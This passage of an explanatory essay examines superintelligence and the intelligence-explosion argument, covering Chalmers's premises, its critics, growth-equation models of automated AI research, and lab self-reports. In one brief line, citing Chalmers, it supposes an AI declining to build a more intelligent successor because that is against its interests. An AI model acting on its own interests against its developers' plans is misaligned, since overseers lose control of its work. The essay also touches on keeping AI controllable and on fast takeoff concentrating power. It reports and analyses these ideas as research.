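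Computational complexity imposes a similar limit. A foundation choosing which of 50 projects to fund has 2^50 possible combinations, or about a quadrillion, and each extra project doubles the number. If the foundation has to check them all, a computer a thousand times as fast lets it consider only about ten more projects in the same time. Clever methods often avoid checking every combination, but for many important types of problem nobody knows a method that is always fast.

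Experiments take time too. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five of them spent thinking and five waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. With p = 0.5 and s = 1,000, the thinking takes less than two days, but the project still takes five years, so it is only about twice as fast. If thinking made up 90 percent of the project, it would be about ten times as fast.

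These limits also apply to people, so they don't rule out a machine that is far better than people. Chess engines beat every human player even though nobody has worked out perfect play. A better scientist might also choose more informative experiments, run several at once or replace some with simulations. The limits are a stronger objection to the idea that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but none of the definitions in the table implies that. A machine might be far better than any doctor at choosing drugs to test and still need years to find out whether one was safe.

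The lack of a unit for "far exceeds" is harder to get around. Chess has one, the Elo rating. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, her expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400)).

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99, so people can agree on the size of a lead even if they disagree about whether it is "far". Most fields have no such scale. If the best doctor makes the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time and a machine does so 99 percent of the time, the machine is right a tenth more often but makes a tenth as many mistakes. Both comparisons are fair, but they make the margin look very different.

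The word "superintelligence" is vague, but it has clear cases. A machine that solved a famous open problem every morning would far exceed all mathematicians on any reasonable measure. Clear cases are enough for a philosopher asking what such machines would be like, but lawmakers who want to ban them and forecasters who want to predict when they will arrive need a test. The test might require a system to do in a week what the best team in a field does in a year, with experts judging the results without knowing who produced them. Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but people could check whether a system had met it.

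### Where AGI ends and ASI begins

Machines surpass people in some skills long before they match them in others. They passed the best human at chess in 1997 and were beating the best Go players by 2017, but they still can't do many ordinary jobs reliably. If AGI requires human ability at everything, the first AGI will probably be far above human level in many skills by the time it reaches human level in its weakest.

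Uneven progress can reverse the expected order. The following dates are invented, for a system that has five skills and takes three years in each to go from the level of the median professional to better than every human.

| Skill | Matches the median professional | Better than every human |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2026 | 2029 |
| Programming | 2027 | 2030 |
| Law | 2030 | 2033 |
| Management | 2034 | 2037 |
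| Counselling | 2038 | 2041 |

Someone who follows *Levels of AGI* and counts three skills out of five as "most" would date AGI to 2030 and superintelligence to 2033, while someone who requires all five would date them to 2038 and 2041. The second person would date AGI five years later than the first dated superintelligence, even though they agree on every fact about the system. The 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence is also hard to classify, because a machine that beats workers at every task already exceeds most definitions of AGI.

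Chen, who argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, defines AGI by comparing machines with individual people, and superintelligence by comparing them with leading experts across almost all areas of thought. According to Hindustan Times, he estimated in February 2026 that superintelligence might be about five years away, and by September he thought it could come within a year. He said that showing a system was superintelligent would take much broader testing than anyone had done. His definition apparently stayed the same while his estimate changed, so at least some of the uncertainty is about the pace of progress.

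The three-year gaps in the table are an assumption about that pace. If systems skilled at programming and mathematics speed up the development of their successors, as Good expected, the later gaps could be much shorter than the earlier ones.

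## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good expected progress to speed up because designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would be better at this too, so it "could design even better machines", and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many writers leave out this condition, but Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

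Good described the idea as early as 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Good (1962) started the process at a lower level of intelligence. He thought that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the cost, and one with the baby Newton's for slightly more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

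### The premises

Good left several steps unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers filled them in, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made it much easier to see where someone might disagree. In condensed form, the argument goes like this:

1. Human-level AI will exist.
2. Its makers will use a method that they can extend to produce AI more intelligent than any person.
3. From then on, each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system.
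4. Nothing stops the process early.
5. So there will be AI far beyond human level.

Chalmers uses "human-level" to mean at least as intelligent as an average person. He uses "far beyond" to mean roughly as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about proportionate gains, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains start at 10 percent and halve with each generation, the total gain never reaches 22 percent, however many generations there are.

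The premises determine how far intelligence rises, but not how quickly. The hundredfold gain takes about 12 years if each of the 49 generations takes three months, and 147 years if each takes three years. Chalmers allowed decades to get from human-level AI to AI better than any person, and decades more to reach superintelligence, though he thought years might be reasonable.

He expected the later steps to go faster because the designers would be running on faster computers. The extreme form of this idea is a separate argument for a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The laws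 of physics would end the process well before that, as Chalmers acknowledges, but computers could still become much faster in a short time.

### What counts as an explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI. It can lead to an intelligence explosion, but it can also fade out, for example if each gain is half the size of the one before.

People use "technological singularity" in at least three ways. Loosely, it means technological change so rapid that nobody can predict its consequences. Strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers prefers a moderate sense, in which it means an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, and his paper *The Singularity: A Reply* treats the two terms as synonyms. Thorstad's definition in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) also requires growth to continue until it causes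 a fundamental break in human history.

"Takeoff" usually refers to the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, and it is called fast, moderate or slow depending on how long it lasts. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it takes months or years. Chalmers allowed decades for each step, which would make the takeoff slow. People who accept Good's argument can therefore still disagree about whether anyone would have time to react.

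Explosive economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces, so it differs from an intelligence explosion, which is a rise in what AI can do. Thorstad notes that leading theories of growth predict runaway economic growth if AI makes technology advance fast enough. But AI could improve very quickly while factories, regulators and customers took years to catch up. Technological progress could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could produce a century's worth of progress in a decade, even if it did nothing to improve AI.

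### Software, chip technology and chip production

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI can help improve AI. These loops depend on the physical world to very different degrees.

| Loop | What AI does | What it needs from the physical world | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | Existing chips and the power to run them | About 3 months to train a leading model | 13 factors of ten |
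| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Laboratory experiments and refitted factories | Many months to make enough of the new chips | A further 6 |
| Chip production | Makes more chips, using robots | Mines, transport and new factories | Years to build a factory | A further 5, or 14 using all the sun's energy |

The last column gives rough estimates of how far each loop could increase effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) before reaching physical limits. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute (three factors of ten) has produced about as much improvement as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that relationship held, software alone would have room for about four more jumps of that size. That is a big assumption, since it extends a short record of past models over a trillionfold increase.

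Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software work first, because it is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data and can watch their own staff do it. Chip design is also virtual, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, which have developed slowly.

The loops would probably start in this order and add to one another, so there are three likely kinds of explosion. A software explosion uses only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion adds chip technology, and a full-stack explosion also adds chip production. If software improvements slow down, better chips could make progress accelerate again. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent with chip technology and 90 percent with all three, assuming that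 people don't interfere through regulation or war.

The kind of explosion also affects who would control it. A software explosion would probably happen in the United States and give most power to whoever owned the chips and algorithms. One that needed better chips would also involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

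### Why automating AI research may be enough

In the software loop, AI agents could write training code, run experiments and train a new model, as human engineers do now. The new model would then take over the research. The old model would stay unchanged, so the loop doesn't need a program that edits its own code, which is how people often picture self-improving AI.

The loop doesn't require a system that matches humans in every field. Chalmers shows that his argument still works if "intelligence" is replaced by any ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, and that system can build a still better one, and so on, programming ability will explode. In principle, the first system could be well below human level overall. A system that was very bad at counselling and couldn't assemble a model car might start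 the process years before anyone announced AGI, and long before high-level machine intelligence arrived.

However, the explosion might stay limited to a narrow set of abilities. A brilliant programmer may be no good at making peace between countries. Chalmers suggests that better designers could at least build other systems with the abilities they lack. This is plausible for chess, where a system can practise against itself, but less so for medicine, where even a brilliant designer needs data from patients.

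AI may progress quickly without recursive self-improvement. In December 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, pointed out that AI had recently improved very rapidly at Go without redesigning itself. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he calls recursive self-improvement only one part of the wider question of how AI gains abilities.

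### Whether AI can reach human level and go beyond it

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

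Some philosophers deny that a computer can do everything a brain does, and others deny that a machine that behaves intelligently really understands anything. Chalmers replies to the first group that the AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could build a machine that relies on it too. He answers the second group by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, because a machine that designs better machines will have the same effect on the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

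The next premise requires a method that people can extend to produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better wouldn't produce smarter babies. Simulating a brain more exactly would also only produce a more faithful copy. Machine learning looks much easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

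Chollet disputed the idea that a better brain is enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In the summary of his 2017 essay, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that intelligence is "situational" and that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He held that people's surroundings, not their brains, currently limit what they can do. On this view, Newton's brain would not have produced calculus in the Stone Age, and a much better artificial brain in today's world might not achieve much more than current scientists do.

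Chollet mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Better brains allowed people to build the culture that Chollet considers so important, while chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned algebra. AI also starts with much of that culture, because developers train it on human writing. Chollet's point has more force where progress depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the results of experiments that nobody has run.

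### Whether the gains keep coming

Thorstad thinks the argument fails at the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defends the thesis partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

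Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Drug researchers had not become less hardworking or less intelligent, so replacing them with machines would not replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

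The objection that research problems get harder is serious but not decisive, because research effort can grow too. Thorstad cites a finding that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at roughly the same rate over that period because companies spent vastly more on research. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would provide more and better researchers. The outcome depends on whether this research effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and we can't tell that from philosophical argument alone, without measurements.

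Thorstad also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the things engineers improve. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather forecasting.

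The chess example is weaker than it looks because the same progress can look linear or explosive depending on the scale. On the Elo scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers recognises that his own argument has this problem too, since "10 percent more intelligent" means little without an agreed unit. A more useful measure is how long each improvement takes compared with the last, which doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

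### Whether something stops the process

Even if better AI systems keep getting better at designing AI, some other part of the work may not speed up, just as clinical trials limit the pace of drug development. If that part takes a tenth of the time now spent on AI research, the research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks of this sort in hardware, since people have to mine materials, build factories and generate power. Physics also limits hardware progress, since the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

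A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. But research would then continue at that pace unless somebody found a way to shrink the remaining tenth. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against a runaway process than against a very fast one. They also matter less to a software explosion than to one that depends on building factories, although software research still needs chips for its experiments.

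Chalmers thinks it more likely that somebody will choose to stop. People might ban the research, or an AI might decide that creating a more intelligent successor is against its interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't prevent such research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### Whether one project could outrun the world

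Many people who accept the argument believe that a single machine or company would pull ahead of everyone else, but the argument doesn't depend on this. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small team's AI might find deep improvements to its own thinking and quickly surpass the rest of the world. Hanson thought that abilities come mostly from many small innovations, which competitors sell, copy and build on. In that case, the whole economy would speed up more or less together.

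The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI improves and how quickly ideas spread between laboratories. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's system is about 19 percent better. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as good. But if the rival can copy each new idea after two weeks, the leader's advantage falls to about 40 percent, even with monthly doubling.

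Hanson's view fits the industry's record so far. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index. This record is weaker evidence about a period when AI does the research, because companies could keep their best models private, leaving competitors less to copy.

### What 25 researchers thought

Many people who build AI take the argument seriously, though they disagree about how far it goes. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

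Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research projects and finally runs whole projects alone. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would reserve models with this ability for internal use, half expected them to.

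Participants who took the risk seriously did not necessarily expect an explosion. In sixteen interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard. Only one or two participants rejected recursive improvement altogether; the paper gives both figures in different places.

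Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work.

The two groups also work in different surroundings. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly, with encouragement from their bosses, and had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. One academic said that anyone raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company staff may know more about what the newest systems can do, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have investors to impress. The split could come from company staff having better evidence or from the two groups having different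 incentives.

The numbers can't be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The comparison between companies and universities is mainly between seven people and nine. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort some of the participants' positions.

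The interviews also took place before any of the models released in 2026. Some participants named results that would change their minds, which makes their views easier to check than most. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, but said it would be a real milestone if AI invented a much more efficient way to train models. The student expected this to happen within a year or two.

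## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation describing how research makes an economy more productive. It models how growing research effort can offset the dwindling supply of easy discoveries that Thorstad describes. Other researchers have since applied it to farming, medicine, computer chips and AI software.

### The growth equation

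In the AI version, A stands for software efficiency, which is how much useful work a given set of chips can do with the best available programs. If engineers find a way to get the same answers with half the computing, A doubles. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write the equation, in slightly different letters, as

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
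- λ (lambda) measures the gain from more effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only 1.4 times as fast, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

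Suppose λ and β are both 1, and 100 researchers double efficiency in a year. The same 100 people would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. To keep doubling efficiency every year, their company would have to double its staff every year too.

AI researchers change this because they are software. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of them. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

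growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency rises. Economists call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.25, a doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, which supplies more than enough AI researchers for the next doubling of effort.

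### Two cases

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If λ is still 1 but β is 1.25, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before. The following times assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| Rise in efficiency | Time if r = 1.25 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
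|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32-fold | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 1,000-fold | 2.9 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| Million-fold | 3.6 years | 10 years | 82 years |

With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Together they take 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first doubling. Efficiency would in theory become infinite in just under four years.

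Even if r is below 1, progress can be very fast for a few years. Suppose efficiency is doubling every six months when AI takes over the research and immediately multiplies research effort by ten. If λ is 1, growth becomes ten times as fast. If r is 0.8, growth then slows and returns to its original rate after about two and a half years, by which time efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. The size of the initial jump may therefore matter more to people living through it than whether progress keeps accelerating, which depends on r.

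### Why the infinity can't happen

A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, and any useful task needs at least some of them, so efficiency has a limit. Some kinds of improvement reach their limit very soon. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of low-level code that runs a chip at 50 percent efficiency, which perfect code would only double.

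Davidson and colleagues roughly estimate that software could improve by 13 factors of ten, or about 43 doublings. With r at 1.25 and a first doubling of six months, every doubling from the seventh onwards would take less than three months, which is about how long it takes to train a leading model. The 43rd would take about 13 hours. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that better algorithms have also made training runs and experiments more efficient, so these could get shorter too. Shorter runs could keep up for several more doublings, but it is hard to imagine a laboratory inventing, training and checking a new model in 13 hours.

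The infinity probably means that the equation stops applying at some point. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, add a limit on how much software can improve to a similar model. They guess that fully automating AI research has about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time.

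### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, is easier to estimate. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho made an early estimate of r from Stockfish, a frequently updated chess engine. They tracked how much the computing needed to play at a given level fell between 2013 and 2024. Their estimate was about 0.83, which would mean that automated research on chess engines slows down.

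Later estimates are mostly higher. Eth and Davidson compared the pace of progress in several areas of software with the growth in research effort, and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden started from computer vision, which teaches computers to recognise images. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The newest figure, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), is based mainly on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance.

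| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

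Most of these ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down. Values of r close to 1 would also be hard to tell apart for years. With λ at 1, ten doublings take about 8.2 times as long as the first if r is 1.07, and about 10.3 times as long if r is 0.99.

Research effort is the harder part of the ratio to measure. Erdil and colleagues point out that someone studying chess engines could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. If efficiency and the narrow group both double every year, r is 1 by the first count. If the wider group grows by 40 percent a year over the same period, the second count gives an r of about 2. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who measured research productivity across many industries, gave up on analysing the falling price of light because too many kinds of research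 had contributed to it, from power stations to LEDs. Erdil and colleagues warn that often no measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

Past progress in software may also have depended heavily on the growing supply of computers for experiments. If so, a figure for r based on the number of researchers overstates their contribution, and adding a million AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the table suggests.

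### When researchers have to wait for experiments

A bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker. If AI research is like this, extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another, with higher values meaning easier replacement. If researchers' pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using about 10 percent more computing per researcher, σ is about 1.

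Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this into the growth equation by making research effort depend on both computing for experiments, K, and the number of researchers, L:

R = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1 ÷ s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

The weight γ (gamma) is how much experiments matter compared with researchers. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The figures below assume that experiments and researchers have equal weight and that the computing for experiments stays fixed.

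| Increase in researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 1.9998 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort. This limit depends on the weight given to experiments, and would be tenfold if that weight were one tenth.

The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion on their own.

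The estimate of σ uses 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing. Testing an idea on a model close to the state of the art takes more computing as the leading models get bigger, so a company's computing can grow every year without allowing it to run more of these tests. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

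The same records thus support opposite conclusions, and they are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, their estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the crucial value of 1 but close enough that the difference may be noise.

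The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. People already test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones. If AIs that do research keep getting better at this, they will need fewer large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate will be too pessimistic. If they are only as good at it as people, large experiments will remain a bottleneck.

Some software improvements also work only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as models get bigger contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that help equally at any size contributed the remaining factor of about 2.6. AI researchers with a fixed set of chips might therefore soon run out of useful discoveries. But companies were building ever-larger models in those years, so they had good reason to look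 for methods that suited large models. Researchers who couldn't get more chips might look for different methods.

### Making AI researchers cheaper and more capable

In the simple equation, enough weak researchers are equal to one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

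For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to become cheaper to run and take on new tasks, both fast enough. If it only gets cheaper, the people doing the remaining tasks hold everything up. The same chips have to cover more and more work if AI takes on new tasks without getting cheaper.

If AI can do all but a tenth of the work, the limit may be well above the tenfold speed-up calculated earlier. People can move from the automated tasks to the remaining tenth, and plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. Tadepalli's central assumption is that σ between tasks is 0.61. At that value, automating half the tasks can raise research output to at most about 6 times its original level, and automating nine tenths can raise it to at most about 370 times.

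Tadepalli measures capability using results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on METR's tests. Combined with the lengths of METR's test tasks, this trend implies that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people can still do. This assumes that long research tasks are much like long test tasks, which is doubtful because a person usually writes the instructions for a test.

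Like r, the returns to capability and to efficiency must each exceed 1. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and the estimate for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the earlier table. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

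The most important unknown is how fast efficiency is growing. Estimates in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it probably overstates the chance of an explosion. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient, which may understate the chance.

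### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Most estimates of r are for a world where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether current AI helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

By their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency, because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

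Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to the 9 percent figure, and at that rate doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

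An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain would have risen from 6 percent per point to 19 percent, which is already above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher.

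Two researchers who co-wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" in METR (2026) and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper's finding that the loop is still too weak is a reasonable best guess, but a little new data could reverse it.

A self-improvement loop could become strong and then weaken, for example if AI can improve only one stage of training and the other stages become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also think a broad acceleration is less likely in the near term than one limited to fields where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics.

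### What the companies have measured

The speed of AI progress is a poor indicator of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that the loop can start amplifying itself before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without that amplification. For example, a company that doubles its chips every few months may improve its models quickly even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

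More direct evidence comes from inside the laboratories, and nearly all of it is self-reported.

| Measure | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
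| How often Claude makes better research decisions than people | 50 percent for 2025 models, 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI at Anthropic | About 4 times | Anthropic's staff, estimating their own gain |
| Productivity gain among technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers in a METR survey, estimating their own gain |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | Near $0 in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

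Anthropic's 26 percent comes from an index by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright. As Tadepalli describes it, they divided the company's research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. They published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. People may still supervise the tasks that AI "leads".

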